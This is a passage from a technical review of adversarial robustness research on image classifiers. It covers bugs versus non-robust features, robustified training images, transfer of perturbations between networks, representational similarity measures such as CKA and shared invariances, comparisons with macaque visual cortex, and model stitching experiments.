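The robust accuracies fit this account. Assuming the SAM network's clean accuracy is about 95%, attacks at 1/255 that exploited bugs succeeded on 4 or 5 of every 100 test images for the SAM network and about 18 for the standard network. Attacks that altered features succeeded on about 12 images for the SAM network and 10 for the standard network. Nearly all of the gain in robustness therefore came from having fewer bugs.

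The gain disappears once the attacker's budget is large enough to change the features. At 3/255, robust accuracy was 7.5% with SAM and 3.7% without it, and at 8/255, the conventional budget, it was below 1% for both. Removing bugs is not enough at 8/255, so much of adversarial training's success there must come from more robust features. But protection against bugs could still be necessary, since a network with robust features and many bugs might be just as easy to fool.

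### Why the robustified data set falls short

Bugs could also explain why standard training on robustified images gave only 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 in Crawford and colleagues' replication, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The new network might have learned the right features from the images but remained vulnerable to bugs.

At 8/255, only 9.6% of successful attacks on the new network scored below 0.10, so most of them changed the ensemble's output for the image. Crawford and colleagues infer instead that the network had gone back to using non-robust features.

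They checked this by making a second-generation data set, inverting images through the new network instead of the adversarially trained one. If the two networks used the same features, the resulting images should have resembled their targets. Instead, they still looked mostly like their starting images, as happens with a standard network.

Their explanation is that robust features contain useful non-robust ones. A network trained normally on robustified images can learn these non-robust features because nothing in its training penalises them. On this view, the features a network uses depend on both the data set and how the network learns to process the images.

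This plausibly explains most of the shortfall, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Crawford and colleagues compared the second-generation images by eye. And because PGD favours features when the budget is large, the scores at 8/255 don't rule out bugs in the new network. At 3/255, 40.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.10. The new network still kept 42.2% robust accuracy at that budget, compared with 3.7% for the standard network, so some of the robustness in the images did carry over.

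### How much depends on the ensemble

Attacks can be misclassified in both directions. For example, an attack on a real feature will look like a bug if the attacked network relies on that feature but its retrained copies ignore it. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an extreme case in which two models trained on separate parts of the input could both be accurate and vulnerable to attack, yet an attack tailored to one would not affect the other.

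*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can happen even when networks see the same whole images. The researchers trained three small residual networks on CIFAR-10 to rely on different non-robust features. The networks' combined accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of normally trained networks, but only 3–6% of successful attacks on one network fooled another. The ensemble test could count many of these attacks as bugs. However, this took deliberate training, and the paper notes that networks trained normally on the same data tend to share weaknesses.

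The choice of ensemble also matters. Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between models trained by different methods, so if the ensemble was trained by a different method from the attacked model, its output might change little even when the attack had altered the image's features.

The opposite mistake is to count a quirk of the shared training data as a feature. All the networks in the ensemble train on the same images, so they may learn the same chance patterns or mislabelled examples. In the test of the robustified data set, they also share any artefacts of the inversion. A perturbation that exploits these would change the ensemble's output without using a feature of real photographs.

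Training new networks on the perturbations is a partly independent check, because it tests whether the perturbations contain anything useful. But Crawford and colleagues applied this check and the one with random crops and flips to perturbations designed not to transfer, and not to ordinary PGD attacks that happened to score low. They also note that bugs and feature-based attacks probably lie on a continuum, and that the assumption may fail where training runs vary a lot. The shift towards features at larger budgets is clear, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

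The result for SAM needs careful interpretation because SAM may make networks more alike. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, found that the input gradients of SAM-trained networks align better with those of other networks. In one test, training the source network with SAM raised the success rate of transferred attacks against a DenseNet-121 from 42.7% to 72.8%. *Going Further* (2023) also reports better transfer from SAM-trained networks. Greater similarity alone would lower the share of attacks that look like bugs, but it wouldn't explain why fewer attacks succeed at 1/255.

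It could also distort the comparison of feature robustness. The search for the smallest feature-altering perturbation follows the ensemble's gradient, which is a better guide when the networks are more alike. SAM could therefore have made the features somewhat more robust and the search more efficient, leaving the measured perturbation size at 0.013. If different networks share robust features more widely than non-robust ones, as Springer and colleagues propose, the same bias would make the fourfold increase from adversarial training an underestimate.

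## Robust features inside standard networks

Li and Li's theory implies that a standard network contains almost no robust features, while Allen-Zhu and Li's implies that it already contains most of them. Springer and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this disagreement. They showed robustified images to a network trained only on ordinary photographs, instead of training a new network on those images. If the standard network recognises them, it must respond to some of the patterns that the adversarially trained network uses.

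### Whole patterns, parts and artefacts

Springer and colleagues sort the patterns a network might respond to into three types:

- **Type A** patterns are whole and recognisable, such as the shape of a dog. Robust features respond to these.
- **Type B** patterns are small, predictive parts of type A patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. A part may look meaningless on its own, and a small perturbation can change it.
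- **Type C** patterns are artefacts of the data set. They predict the label but have nothing to do with any recognisable pattern. An example would be a faint compression pattern that happened to be more common in pictures of ships.

They call type B patterns "entangled" with robust features, and suggest that many of a standard network's non-robust features respond to type B patterns. If so, standard and robust networks respond to the same objects but depend on different parts of them. If most non-robust features respond to type C patterns instead, the two kinds of network have much less in common.

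### A standard network on robustified test images

Springer and colleagues adversarially trained several ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with L2 budgets (ε) of up to 1. They used each of these networks, and a standard one (ε = 0), to invert the test images, starting from other test images chosen at random. The table shows how well two networks classified the resulting images.

| Training budget of the network used to make the images | Accuracy of a standard network | Accuracy of a robust network (ε = 1/2) |
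|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 94.1% | 86.5% |
| 0 | 58.3% | 9.9% |
| 1/256 | 77.3% | 10.0% |
| 1/32 | 83.7% | 11.1% |
| 1/16 | 79.9% | 18.2% |
| 1/8 | 79.0% | 44.5% |
| 1/4 | 75.1% | 70.5% |
| 1/2 | 69.2% | 86.5% |
| 1 | 56.3% | 70.0% |

At ε = 0, a standard network correctly classifies 58.3% of images made with another standard network. Springer and colleagues infer that standard networks have many features that they don't share. A little adversarial training seems to remove these, so accuracy rises to a peak at ε = 1/32. At larger ε, the network used to make the images stops using some patterns that standard networks find useful, and the images contain fewer of them. Springer and colleagues speculate that type C patterns disappear while type B patterns may remain.

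The peak is weak evidence about the features that adversarially trained networks normally use, because a budget of 1/32 is tiny. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each colour value by about a seventh of one step out of 255. Images made at this budget still look much like their starting images, and the robust network in the table scores barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The patterns that the standard network detects so well at 1/32 are therefore mostly non-robust at a budget of 1/2.

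The bottom two rows are better evidence of shared features. The standard network correctly classifies 69.2% of the images made at a budget of 1/2, against 86.5% for the robust network. At a budget of 1, the figures are 56.3% and 70.0%. Some of the drop in accuracy between these rows probably comes from the images, since networks trained with larger budgets are less accurate even on ordinary photographs, and their representations presumably carry less information about the class.

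Repeating the experiment with ResNet-20 networks on nine groups of ImageNet classes gave a curve of the same shape, with 51.9% at 0, 76.7% at 1/32 and 47.2% at 1. These percentages are hard to interpret. Springer and colleagues put chance at 11.1%, but 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes they list are dogs, so unless they balanced the test set, a network could score about 58% by always answering "dog".

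### Evidence of entanglement

Springer and colleagues looked for type B patterns in networks that had only non-robust features to learn from. They followed the relabelling method of Ilyas and colleagues, with perturbations of L2 size up to 0.5. In the random-label version, they perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image ten times, once towards each class.

A network trained on this set should fail on robustified images if fragile and robust features are unrelated. If they are entangled, it should do better than chance, because an inversion that produces a whole cat also produces the whiskers.

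| Training budget of the network used to make the images | Trained with random labels | Trained with permuted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| 0 | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| 1/256 | 35.1% | 15.8% |
| 1/32 | 26.2% | 11.3% |
| 1/16 | 23.3% | 11.1% |
| 1/8 | 22.6% | 11.0% |
| 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% |
| 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% |

The network trained with random labels always scores above the 10% expected from guessing, but leakage could explain this. Goh got 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images using only leaked robust features, and the random-label network scores about the same on most of the robustified sets.

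The permuted labels control for leakage, since robust features learned from them should push the score below 10%. The control's score stays above 10% at every budget, but only slightly for budgets between 1/32 and 1/8. In Springer and colleagues' figures, the score is lowest at intermediate ε, although they write that it approaches chance when ε is large. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points, and the difference between two training runs could well be larger.

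The rows for images made at 1/2 and 1 matter most, and the control scores 14.3% and 13.2% in those rows. These are not the rows near chance, which favors the hypothesis. The training perturbations had a budget of 0.5, so the network learned features that a change of that size can reverse. Images made at 1/32 may contain many such features without any entanglement. Only the images made at 1/2 and 1 should be limited to features that survive a perturbation of 0.5.

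That effect is small, but it is a lower bound, because any robust feature the network did learn lowers its score. So some fragile features of standard networks do seem to be parts of robust ones. The experiment doesn't show what share of them are, and it doesn't rule out type C patterns.

### Perturbations that carry over

If a perturbation made for one network pushes a second network towards the same wrong class, the two networks probably respond to some pattern in the same way. Springer and colleagues therefore expected perturbations made on robust networks to fool standard networks more often than perturbations made on other standard networks do. This was true of slightly robust networks, especially when the attacker targeted a particular class.

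Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, extended the result to ImageNet. Perturbations made on a slightly robust convolutional network carried over better than those made on a standard one to other convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The benefit shrank again as the training budget grew. The results followed the same pattern when they perturbed images to imitate another image's whole representation rather than just its class. They conclude that a slightly robust network shares features with every standard network they tested, even though standard networks share few with one another. They suggest that very robust networks ignore many of the fragile features that standard networks use.

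This result isn't fully independent of the evidence from robustified images. An image made at 1/32 still looks like its starting image but has the representation of another image. It is in effect an attack on the slightly robust network, and 83.7% is the rate at which that attack transfers.

There is also another explanation for the improvement. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang and colleagues attribute it to two opposing effects of adversarial training. One is that the loss becomes smoother. Near a minimum of the loss, the worst perturbation of size ε raises it by about

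$$\tfrac12\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2,$$

where σ is the largest curvature of the loss around the image. Adversarial training penalises this increase and so reduces σ. An attack on a smoother network is less likely to depend on fine irregularities that other networks lack. The other effect is that the network's gradients become less similar to those of standard networks. Smoothness improves quickly at small budgets and then levels off, while gradient similarity keeps falling, which would explain why perturbations carry over best from slightly robust networks.

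On this account, perturbations could carry over better even if the networks shared fewer features. However, gradient similarity measures only how two networks respond to very small changes around an image, so it doesn't directly measure shared features either. And smoothness in the first network can't make the second predict the attacker's class unless the second responds to something in the perturbation. That perturbations carry over is good evidence that the networks share some features, but the size of the improvement in transfer doesn't measure how much they share.

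### Could image quality explain the results?

Perhaps adversarially trained networks just produce cleaner images. Gradient descent through a standard network tends to leave noise-like patterns, and a second network might fail on noisy images even if it had the right features. Conversely, images made at large budgets might look too unlike photographs for a standard network to handle.

The standard network classifies images made at a budget of 1/32 better than images made at 1/2, even though the 1/32 images look less like their targets, so visible quality can't explain the peak at 1/32. It might explain some of the decline at larger budgets. But the robust network, which had also trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs and their perturbed versions, still correctly classified 70.0% of the images made at a budget of 1, so those images remain fairly recognizable.

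*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports more direct controls. Its "metamers" are images made by inverting a network's representations, starting from random noise so that no other picture interferes with the target. Both people and other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers made from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, but did better on those from adversarially trained versions.

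To test the effect of noise, Feather and colleagues penalised roughness when making metamers from a standard AlexNet. People then recognised more of them, but still fewer than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet. Training on random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones didn't help much. They tested the smoothed metamers only on people, not on other networks, but human and network recognition of metamers were closely correlated across the networks they tested. Cleaner images therefore seem to explain only part of why people recognise more metamers from the adversarially trained network.

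Feather and colleagues interpret the results in terms of invariances, the changes to an image that a network does not respond to. A standard network's metamer can look like noise because the network does not respond to differences that people and other networks detect. If adversarial training had added invariances of this kind, the metamers would have become harder for other networks to recognise. They became easier, so Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training mainly removes invariances peculiar to one network. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, however, the correlation between robustness and human recognition of the metamers was weak (0.31) and not statistically significant.

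### Reading a feature and relying on it

A network that can use robust features when nothing else is informative may still rely mainly on other features when it classifies photographs. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task that gives an exact example, because the best classifier for its clean data lets 900 weakly predictive values outweigh one strongly predictive value.

Replacing the weak values with pure noise leaves only the robust feature informative, as in an ideal robustified data set. The noise adds a random amount to the score with a standard deviation of 6. The strong value contributes 2.9, which is enough for the classifier to be right 67% of the time. That is close to what the standard ResNet-50 scored on images made at 1/2, yet this classifier has a robust accuracy of about 0.6% in the original task. A classifier can therefore have high accuracy on robustified images and almost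 no robustness, because the fragile features together outweigh the robust one.

The images made at small budgets suggest that something similar happens in real networks. At a budget of 1/32, the image still looks mostly like the starting image, but its fragile patterns indicate the target. A robust network doesn't detect the target, while the standard network classifies the image as the target 83.7% of the time. When the two kinds of pattern conflict, the standard network usually classifies by the fragile ones.

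Ordinary photographs rarely contain such a strong conflict. *Natural Jammers* compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet images. *Natural Jammers* reports that both were right on 66.1% of them, only the standard network on 10.0%, only the robust network on 4.3%, and neither on 19.6%. Filtering out fine detail left the standard network right on 85.1% of the images that both had classified correctly. Under a stronger filter, it was right on only 23.7% of those that it alone had got right. Coarse patterns therefore seem to be enough for most photographs, but the standard network's advantage over the robust one depends heavily on fine detail. (Fine detail and non-robust features overlap but aren't the same thing.)

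Removing fine detail corrected the standard network's answer on 31.8% of the images that only the robust network had got right. The paper presents this as evidence that fragile patterns had been misleading the standard network. But that network was already wrong on all of these images, so changing them could not lower its accuracy on them. Cropping 2% off the edges removed about a third of the images from this group and added a slightly larger number of new ones. Much of the recovery may reflect borderline decisions that almost any small change can flip.

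Finding robust parts inside a standard network does not by itself show that the network learned them. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) searched normally trained networks with almost no robust accuracy for subnetworks, which keep only some of a network's connections. Some of these subnetworks had decent robustness, but the same search found more robust ones in untrained networks with random weights. The search can evidently produce robustness by choosing which connections to keep.

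Springer and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the standard network unchanged. Their test supports a middle position between the two theories, in which standard training learns many patterns that robust networks use but gives them too little influence to withstand an attack. Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel analysis fits this view. They found that adversarial training favours the features with the largest eigenvalues, which tend to be robust, much more strongly than standard training does.

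### Reliance on fragile features in biomedical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) asked how much fragile features matter outside everyday photographs. They used five classification tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that includes X-rays, CT slices, ultrasound and tissue samples. All the networks were WideResNets, and the L-infinity budget was 4/255.

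They repeated the random-label experiment, and the new networks scored well above chance on ordinary test images in every task. On tissue samples, their balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) was 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays, where the task is to detect pneumonia, it was 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Mouton and colleagues didn't run the permuted-label control, so leaked robust features may have contributed to their results. Leakage probably didn't inflate the pneumonia result, though. That dataset has only two classes, so if every example was perturbed toward the wrong class, as their description suggests, the labels were swapped and leakage would have lowered the score.

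Useful fragile features might still have little influence on a network that also has robust ones to learn from. Mouton and colleagues therefore compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy by 2 to 12 points, for example from 88.6% to 76.1% on tissue samples and from 82.9% to 72.6% on retinal scans. The drop only roughly measures how much the standard networks gain from fragile features, because adversarial training may change other things too. Under AutoAttack, the standard networks' accuracy fell to almost zero, while the adversarially trained ones kept between 57% and 74%.

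The standard networks also did badly on images with non-adversarial corruptions such as blur, noise and changes of contrast. On retinal scans, their balanced accuracy averaged 27.7%, compared with 60.9% for the adversarially trained networks. On tissue samples, the figures were 24.9% and 45.8%. Adversarial training gave the best result on every task except pneumonia. The corrupted images still contained patterns that identify the class, since the adversarially trained networks could use them. Either the standard networks hadn't learned these patterns, or damaged fragile patterns outweighed them. Testing the standard networks on robustified medical images would help to tell which, but Mouton and colleagues did not do this. They also note that they used only low-resolution images and one type of convolutional network, and that training on corrupted images might narrow the gap.

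## Whether adversarially trained networks converge on the same features

Adversarially trained networks should come to rely on the same features, whatever their architecture or random starting weights, if the patterns that survive an attack form a single set. But if there are many ways to be robust, the networks may have little in common beyond their resistance to attack.

### Centered kernel alignment

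The activations of two networks on the same N images form two matrices, R and R′, each with a row for every image and a column for every unit. After subtracting each column's mean, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\|R'^{\top}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\,\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F},$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly the units of one network vary together with those of the other. The denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. Rotating a representation, rescaling it or reordering its units leaves the score unchanged. CKA doesn't test whether one network could use the other's representation, as experiments that join halves of two networks do.

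A comparison of two networks with one unit each shows why ordinary photographs inflate CKA, which in this case is the squared correlation between the two units. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, imagines one network that detects cat ears and another that detects cat tails. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images show cats, and each cat's ears and tail are independently visible with 90% probability. The correlation between the detectors is then 0.89 and CKA is 0.79, although the networks rely on different parts of the animal.

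Inverted images remove most of this effect. In Jones's example, inverting an image of a cat through the tail network, starting from a picture of a toucan, gives a toucan with a cat's tail. Adding ears wouldn't bring the tail network's representation closer to the target, so only the tail detector responds to the result. If the 1,000 images are split equally among ten classes and each starting image is drawn at random from a class other than the target's, CKA in this example drops to about 0.01.

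### Similarity between architectures

Jones, Springer and colleagues applied this test to real networks in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022). Nine standard architectures had an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the scores were much lower on inverted images. Much of the apparent similarity therefore came from features that merely occur together.

Similarity between architectures rose with adversarial robustness. Jones and colleagues infer that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. This became known as the modified universality hypothesis, according to which networks trained for the same task needn't converge in general but do under a strong enough constraint, such as robustness.

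On CIFAR-10, Springer and colleagues found that a standard network recognised most images made with a robust network, but a robust network did not recognise most images made with a standard one. Jones reports that the more robust a network is, the more similar it is to every other network, robust or not. The CIFAR-10 figures, however, peak at a very small adversarial training budget instead of rising steadily.

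### Shared invariances

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed a similar test in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. For each ordinary image, they start from random noise and adjust it until a first network represents it in nearly the same way as the original. They then feed the original and generated images to a second network and compute CKA between its two sets of representations. A high score means the second network is insensitive to the same differences as the first.

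The table gives their results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training used an L2 budget of 1, and the networks in each pair started from different random weights. Cells with two numbers give one result for each direction of the test.

| Images made with | Tested on | CKA, ordinary images | Shared invariance | Same prediction on the altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Another standard | 0.97 | 0.56, 0.61 | 34.7%, 52.1% |
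| Adversarially trained | Another adversarially trained | 0.94 | 0.94, 0.93 | 90.1%, 89.1% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 0.54 | 0.51 | 55.5% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 0.54 | 0.41 | 14.0% |

By ordinary CKA, the two standard networks are slightly more alike than the two robust ones. When similarity is measured with the altered images, the robust networks are much more alike than the standard ones. The last two rows show the same one-sided overlap that Jones and colleagues found. Adversarial training also increased shared invariance between different architectures, and between a network trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes.

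Even the robust networks differ in some ways. In a harsher version of the test, Nanda and colleagues searched for images that the first network represents like the original image but the second represents as differently as possible. All the scores fell below 0.10, including those for the two robust networks. This search can produce images far from any photograph, and training on small perturbations guarantees nothing about such images. It was still harder to find images on which two robust networks disagreed than images on which two standard ones did.

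The training method matters too. Nanda and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES and MART, two variants with an adjustable balance between accuracy and robustness. The three networks had the same architecture and similar clean and robust accuracy, but their shared invariance was mostly around 0.5, though ordinary adversarial training and TRADES were more alike. Two networks trained by the same method had scored above 0.9, so random starting weights can't explain the difference. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the methods achieve robustness in very different ways.

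### Four measures on three data sets

Much of the early evidence for convergence relied on ImageNet and CKA, which has several known flaws. Klabunde and colleagues note that a few images can dominate the score and that the choice of images can determine the result in early layers. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that a biased sample of images or units shifts the score, and more data won't correct this. CKA can also fail to detect when a representation loses directions that matter for accuracy.

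Wide layers inflate CKA as well. If two representations are independent random noise with d units each, their CKA on N images averages about d/(N + d). With 2,048 units, the width of a ResNet-50's representation, that is 0.5 for 2,048 images and 0.17 for 10,000. Real representations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their bias is smaller. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for the bias by comparing each score with scores from randomly re-paired data. This works well in its tests, but *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that no estimator can remove the bias of CKA or the squared Procrustes distance in every case.

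The correction can change conclusions. Larger networks had seemed to converge on similar representations, but *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that this trend largely disappears from several global measures after calibration. It also finds that the networks' representations still match in which images are related, but much less in the exact distances between them. Layer width is less likely to explain a trend with robustness, because researchers can compare the same architectures on the same number of images at every training budget.

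Klabunde and colleagues tested whether the convergence of robust networks depends on the measure or the data. They used CKA and three alternatives:

- Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains, min ‖RQ − R′‖_F over all rotations and reflections Q.
- Jaccard similarity takes each image's ten nearest neighbours in both representations and divides the number in common by the number of distinct neighbours. If five of the ten are the same, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.
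- Representation topology divergence compares topological features of the two sets of points, such as clusters and loops.

All the networks were convolutional and trained under the L2 norm. Klabunde and colleagues compared only networks with the same training budget, using the representation layer.

| Data set | Training budgets | Architectures | Ordinary images | Inverted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
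| ImageNet | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 | 7 | Similarity rises with robustness on all four measures | Similarity rises |
| ImageNet100 (100 of the classes) | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 | 4 | Only Jaccard similarity correlates significantly with robustness; similarity is high throughout | Similarity rises |
| CIFAR-10 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 7 | Only Jaccard similarity correlates significantly with robustness; similarity is low | Similarity rises |

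The choice of similarity measure made little difference to the trends, so the convergence on ImageNet isn't an artefact of CKA. The data set mattered more, as the hypothesis did not hold for ordinary images on the two smaller data sets.

These failures are weaker evidence against convergence than they appear. The ImageNet100 comparison used only four architectures, giving six pairs at each budget, and their similarity had little room to rise. The CIFAR-10 networks were not very accurate. A ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 0.5 had 78.7% clean and 37.7% robust accuracy, compared with 90.8% and 70.9% for the network that Ilyas and colleagues trained with the same architecture and budget. Networks that have learned their task poorly may differ for that reason alone. Nanda and colleagues also found that ordinary CKA can stay flat on CIFAR-10 while shared invariance rises steeply.

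The inverted images give the more consistent result, but the way Klabunde and colleagues made them may be a weakness. Their appendix describes altering each ImageNet image in three steps, whereas Jones's published code takes 2,000. If gradient descent stops early, the image still contains much of the starting picture, and two robust networks might represent it alike just because small changes don't affect them. The published examples contain recognisable parts of the target, such as a fish's fins and texture, so the inversion at least partly worked. The results also agree with those of Jones and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues, so the small number of steps is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

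### Predictions on ordinary images

Networks that rely on the same features should usually give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Klabunde and colleagues measured how often two networks assign an image to the same class. Agreement rose with robustness on inverted images but fell on ordinary ones. Comparing the full probability distributions instead of the top class led to the same conclusion. They take this as evidence against strict universality.

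Falling accuracy explains part of the decline in agreement. The seven ImageNet architectures averaged 75.6% clean accuracy after standard training and 63.0% at a training budget of 3. If their errors were independent, two typical networks would both be right on 57% of images in the first case and 40% in the second. According to an appendix to the paper, agreement rises with robustness when measured relative to the range that the accuracies allow. The robust networks still agree much less than they could, so they don't behave almost identically, but the figures don't show that robustness makes networks less alike.

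To find the source of the disagreement in the most robust ImageNet networks, Klabunde and colleagues tested whether the networks' representations differed only for images they classified differently. On three of the four measures, the representations of those images were more similar than those of the rest. On the fourth, Jaccard similarity, they were less similar, but by less than one neighbour out of ten.

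Klabunde and colleagues then tested the remaining component, the final classifier. They replaced it with a new linear classifier and trained this for 30 epochs on ordinary ImageNet images, keeping the representation fixed. The new classifiers agreed with each other more than the original robust networks did, and more than standard networks did, except in pairs that included the weak ResNet-18. As one possible explanation, they suggest that the representations become similar only late in training, leaving the original classifiers too little time to converge.

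The retrained classifiers were less accurate than the original ones and lost some robustness. They were trained only on clean images, so their training did not penalize the use of any fragile signals left in the representation. The extra agreement is therefore not clear evidence of shared robust features, since some of it may come from signals that the original classifiers had learned to discount.

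Transferred attacks compare networks by their behaviour rather than by a similarity score. In Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, a WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 87.6% clean accuracy. Perturbations made for that network reduced its accuracy to 43%, while those made for a robust network half as wide reduced it only to 67%, so less than half of the drop in accuracy carried over. Between the corresponding standard networks, nearly all of it did, with transferred perturbations reducing accuracy to 2% and direct ones reducing it to 0%.

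This means that robust networks keep many weaknesses of their own, but not that standard networks share more features, because almost any disturbance can fool a standard network. Some of the robust networks' weaknesses may be adversarial bugs, which adversarial training reduces without eliminating, and others may arise because the networks weight the same features differently.

### Comparison with macaque visual cortex

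If robust features were the patterns that any good visual system must use, adversarial training should also bring networks closer to animal brains. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) tested this in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, using recordings from two macaques viewing 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. The recordings covered 100 neurons per monkey in V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, two areas involved in recognising objects.

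Their measure compares the evidence for a decision, not the whole representation:

1. Choose two categories, such as cars and boats, and reduce each representation to 25 dimensions.
2. Find the direction in each representation that best separates the two categories.
3. Project every image onto that direction. The result shows how strongly the representation favours "car" over "boat" for that image.
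4. Correlate these values between the two observers, separately within each category, and average over all pairs of categories.

The score is a correlation within categories, so two observers don't score high merely because both can tell cars from boats. They score high if they find the same cars easy to recognize and the same cars hard. A correction based on splitting the neurons or units into halves accounts for noise.

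Adversarial training made networks more similar to each other but no more similar to the macaque brain. Nine adversarially trained networks had an average correlation of 0.69 with each other, even though they included both convolutional networks and transformers. Their correlations with standard networks were much lower. Their average correlation with the two monkeys was 0.27, compared with 0.29 for 43 standard ImageNet networks. The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57.

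The robust networks have relatively low clean accuracy, but that doesn't explain their poor match to the brain. Among the standard networks, those with lower accuracy on ImageNet tended to match the monkeys better, so by that trend the robust networks should have matched them better than average.

The similarity among the robust networks may partly reflect shared training recipes. Six of the networks Qian and colleagues list come from two earlier projects, and Nanda and colleagues' results with TRADES and MART suggest that the recipe matters. The comparison with the brain also rests on few neurons from two monkeys. Even raw pixels had correlations of 0.15 and 0.20 with the monkeys' neural data, so some of the networks' modest match to the brain may come from simple properties of the images.

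The result does not necessarily contradict the finding of Feather and colleagues that people more easily recognise images made by inverting adversarially trained networks, because the two experiments measure different things. A network may respond to patterns that people recognise and still weight them differently when classifying a photograph as a car or a boat.

### Shared features or a shared loss of information

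Robust networks might resemble each other because they encode less information about the image, which leaves fewer ways for them to differ. Two networks that encoded only an image's average colour would look almost identical on any of these tests. Nanda and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a network with a constant output shares every invariance of every other network. Adversarial training does discard useful information, since accuracy on unperturbed images falls.

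Cianfarani and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation. They used CKA to compare the layers within each network and found that distant layers are much more alike in a robust network than in a standard one. The layers became less specialised as the training budget grew, and making the network narrower had a similar effect. The researchers infer that adversarial training uses more of a network's capacity. However, making robust networks several times wider changed the pattern very little, which is hard to explain if these networks simply lack units.

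They also found that networks trained against L2 and L-infinity attacks resemble each other about as much as networks trained against the same kind of attack. This similarity could come from either shared features or a shared loss. Because the comparison used ordinary images, features that occur together may also have inflated the measured similarity.

The table of shared invariances gives more direct evidence that a robust network's representation is not just a coarser version of a standard network's. If it were, any two images with the same representation in the standard network would also have the same representation in the robust one. On images made with a standard network, the robust network had the lowest shared invariance of all, 0.41, and its predictions matched the standard network's only 14% of the time, when chance is about 10%. It must have responded to many differences that the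 standard network did not. The matching in these experiments is only approximate, but that was also true for a second standard network, which scored 0.56 or higher.

Inverting robust networks also shows that their representations keep considerable detail. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) that the inverted images resemble their targets, even when the targets are kinds of images outside the training data. If the network had kept only a few coarse properties, gradient descent could have matched the representation with an image that looked nothing like the target.

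When adversarial training stops networks from using fragile patterns, they have fewer predictive patterns left, so two networks are more likely to use the same ones. The robust-features hypothesis predicts this convergence, and the experiments with inverted images support it for networks trained by the same method. The experiments don't support the broader claim that every robust network must use the same set of features. Adversarial training, TRADES and MART produce similar robustness with only moderate overlap in features, and even networks with very similar representations can weight their features differently and make different mistakes.

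## Which layers carry robustness

Researchers test which layers make a network resist attack by changing the network itself, because similarity scores can't show this. They join some of its layers to another network, or freeze some layers and retrain the rest, and then measure how much robust accuracy is left.

### Model stitching

Model stitching joins the front of one network, f, to the back of another, g. The researcher cuts both networks after layer l, freezes the two halves and trains only a simple map T between them. The stitched network computes

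$$h(x)=g_{>l}\big(T(f_{\le l}(x))\big).$$

T is affine, so it multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. In a convolutional network, it applies the same matrix at every position in the image. It can convert the front's representation into a form the back can use, but it can't do much computation beyond that.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways of training T. Task loss matching adjusts T until the stitched network does its task well. Direct matching brings T's output as close as possible to g's own activations at that layer.

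Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, used task loss matching on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Of their two main robust networks, one had 84.6% clean accuracy and 56.7% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and the other had 80.2% and 52.1%. They cut the networks at eight points, one after each block of layers. To save time, they attacked the stitched networks with a reduced AutoAttack consisting of two versions of PGD, which overstated the robust accuracy of the two main robust networks by about one percentage point.

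They trained T either on clean images or adversarially. The table describes what happened to robust accuracy.

| Front | Back | T trained on clean images | T trained adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Robust | Lost after the first few blocks | Partly kept, but only very near the input |
| Robust | Standard | Kept only near the output | Kept only near the output |
| Robust | Another robust network | Lost in the first half, kept near the output | Kept at every cutting point |
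| Robust | The same network | Lost in the first half, kept near the output | Kept, with a slight loss |

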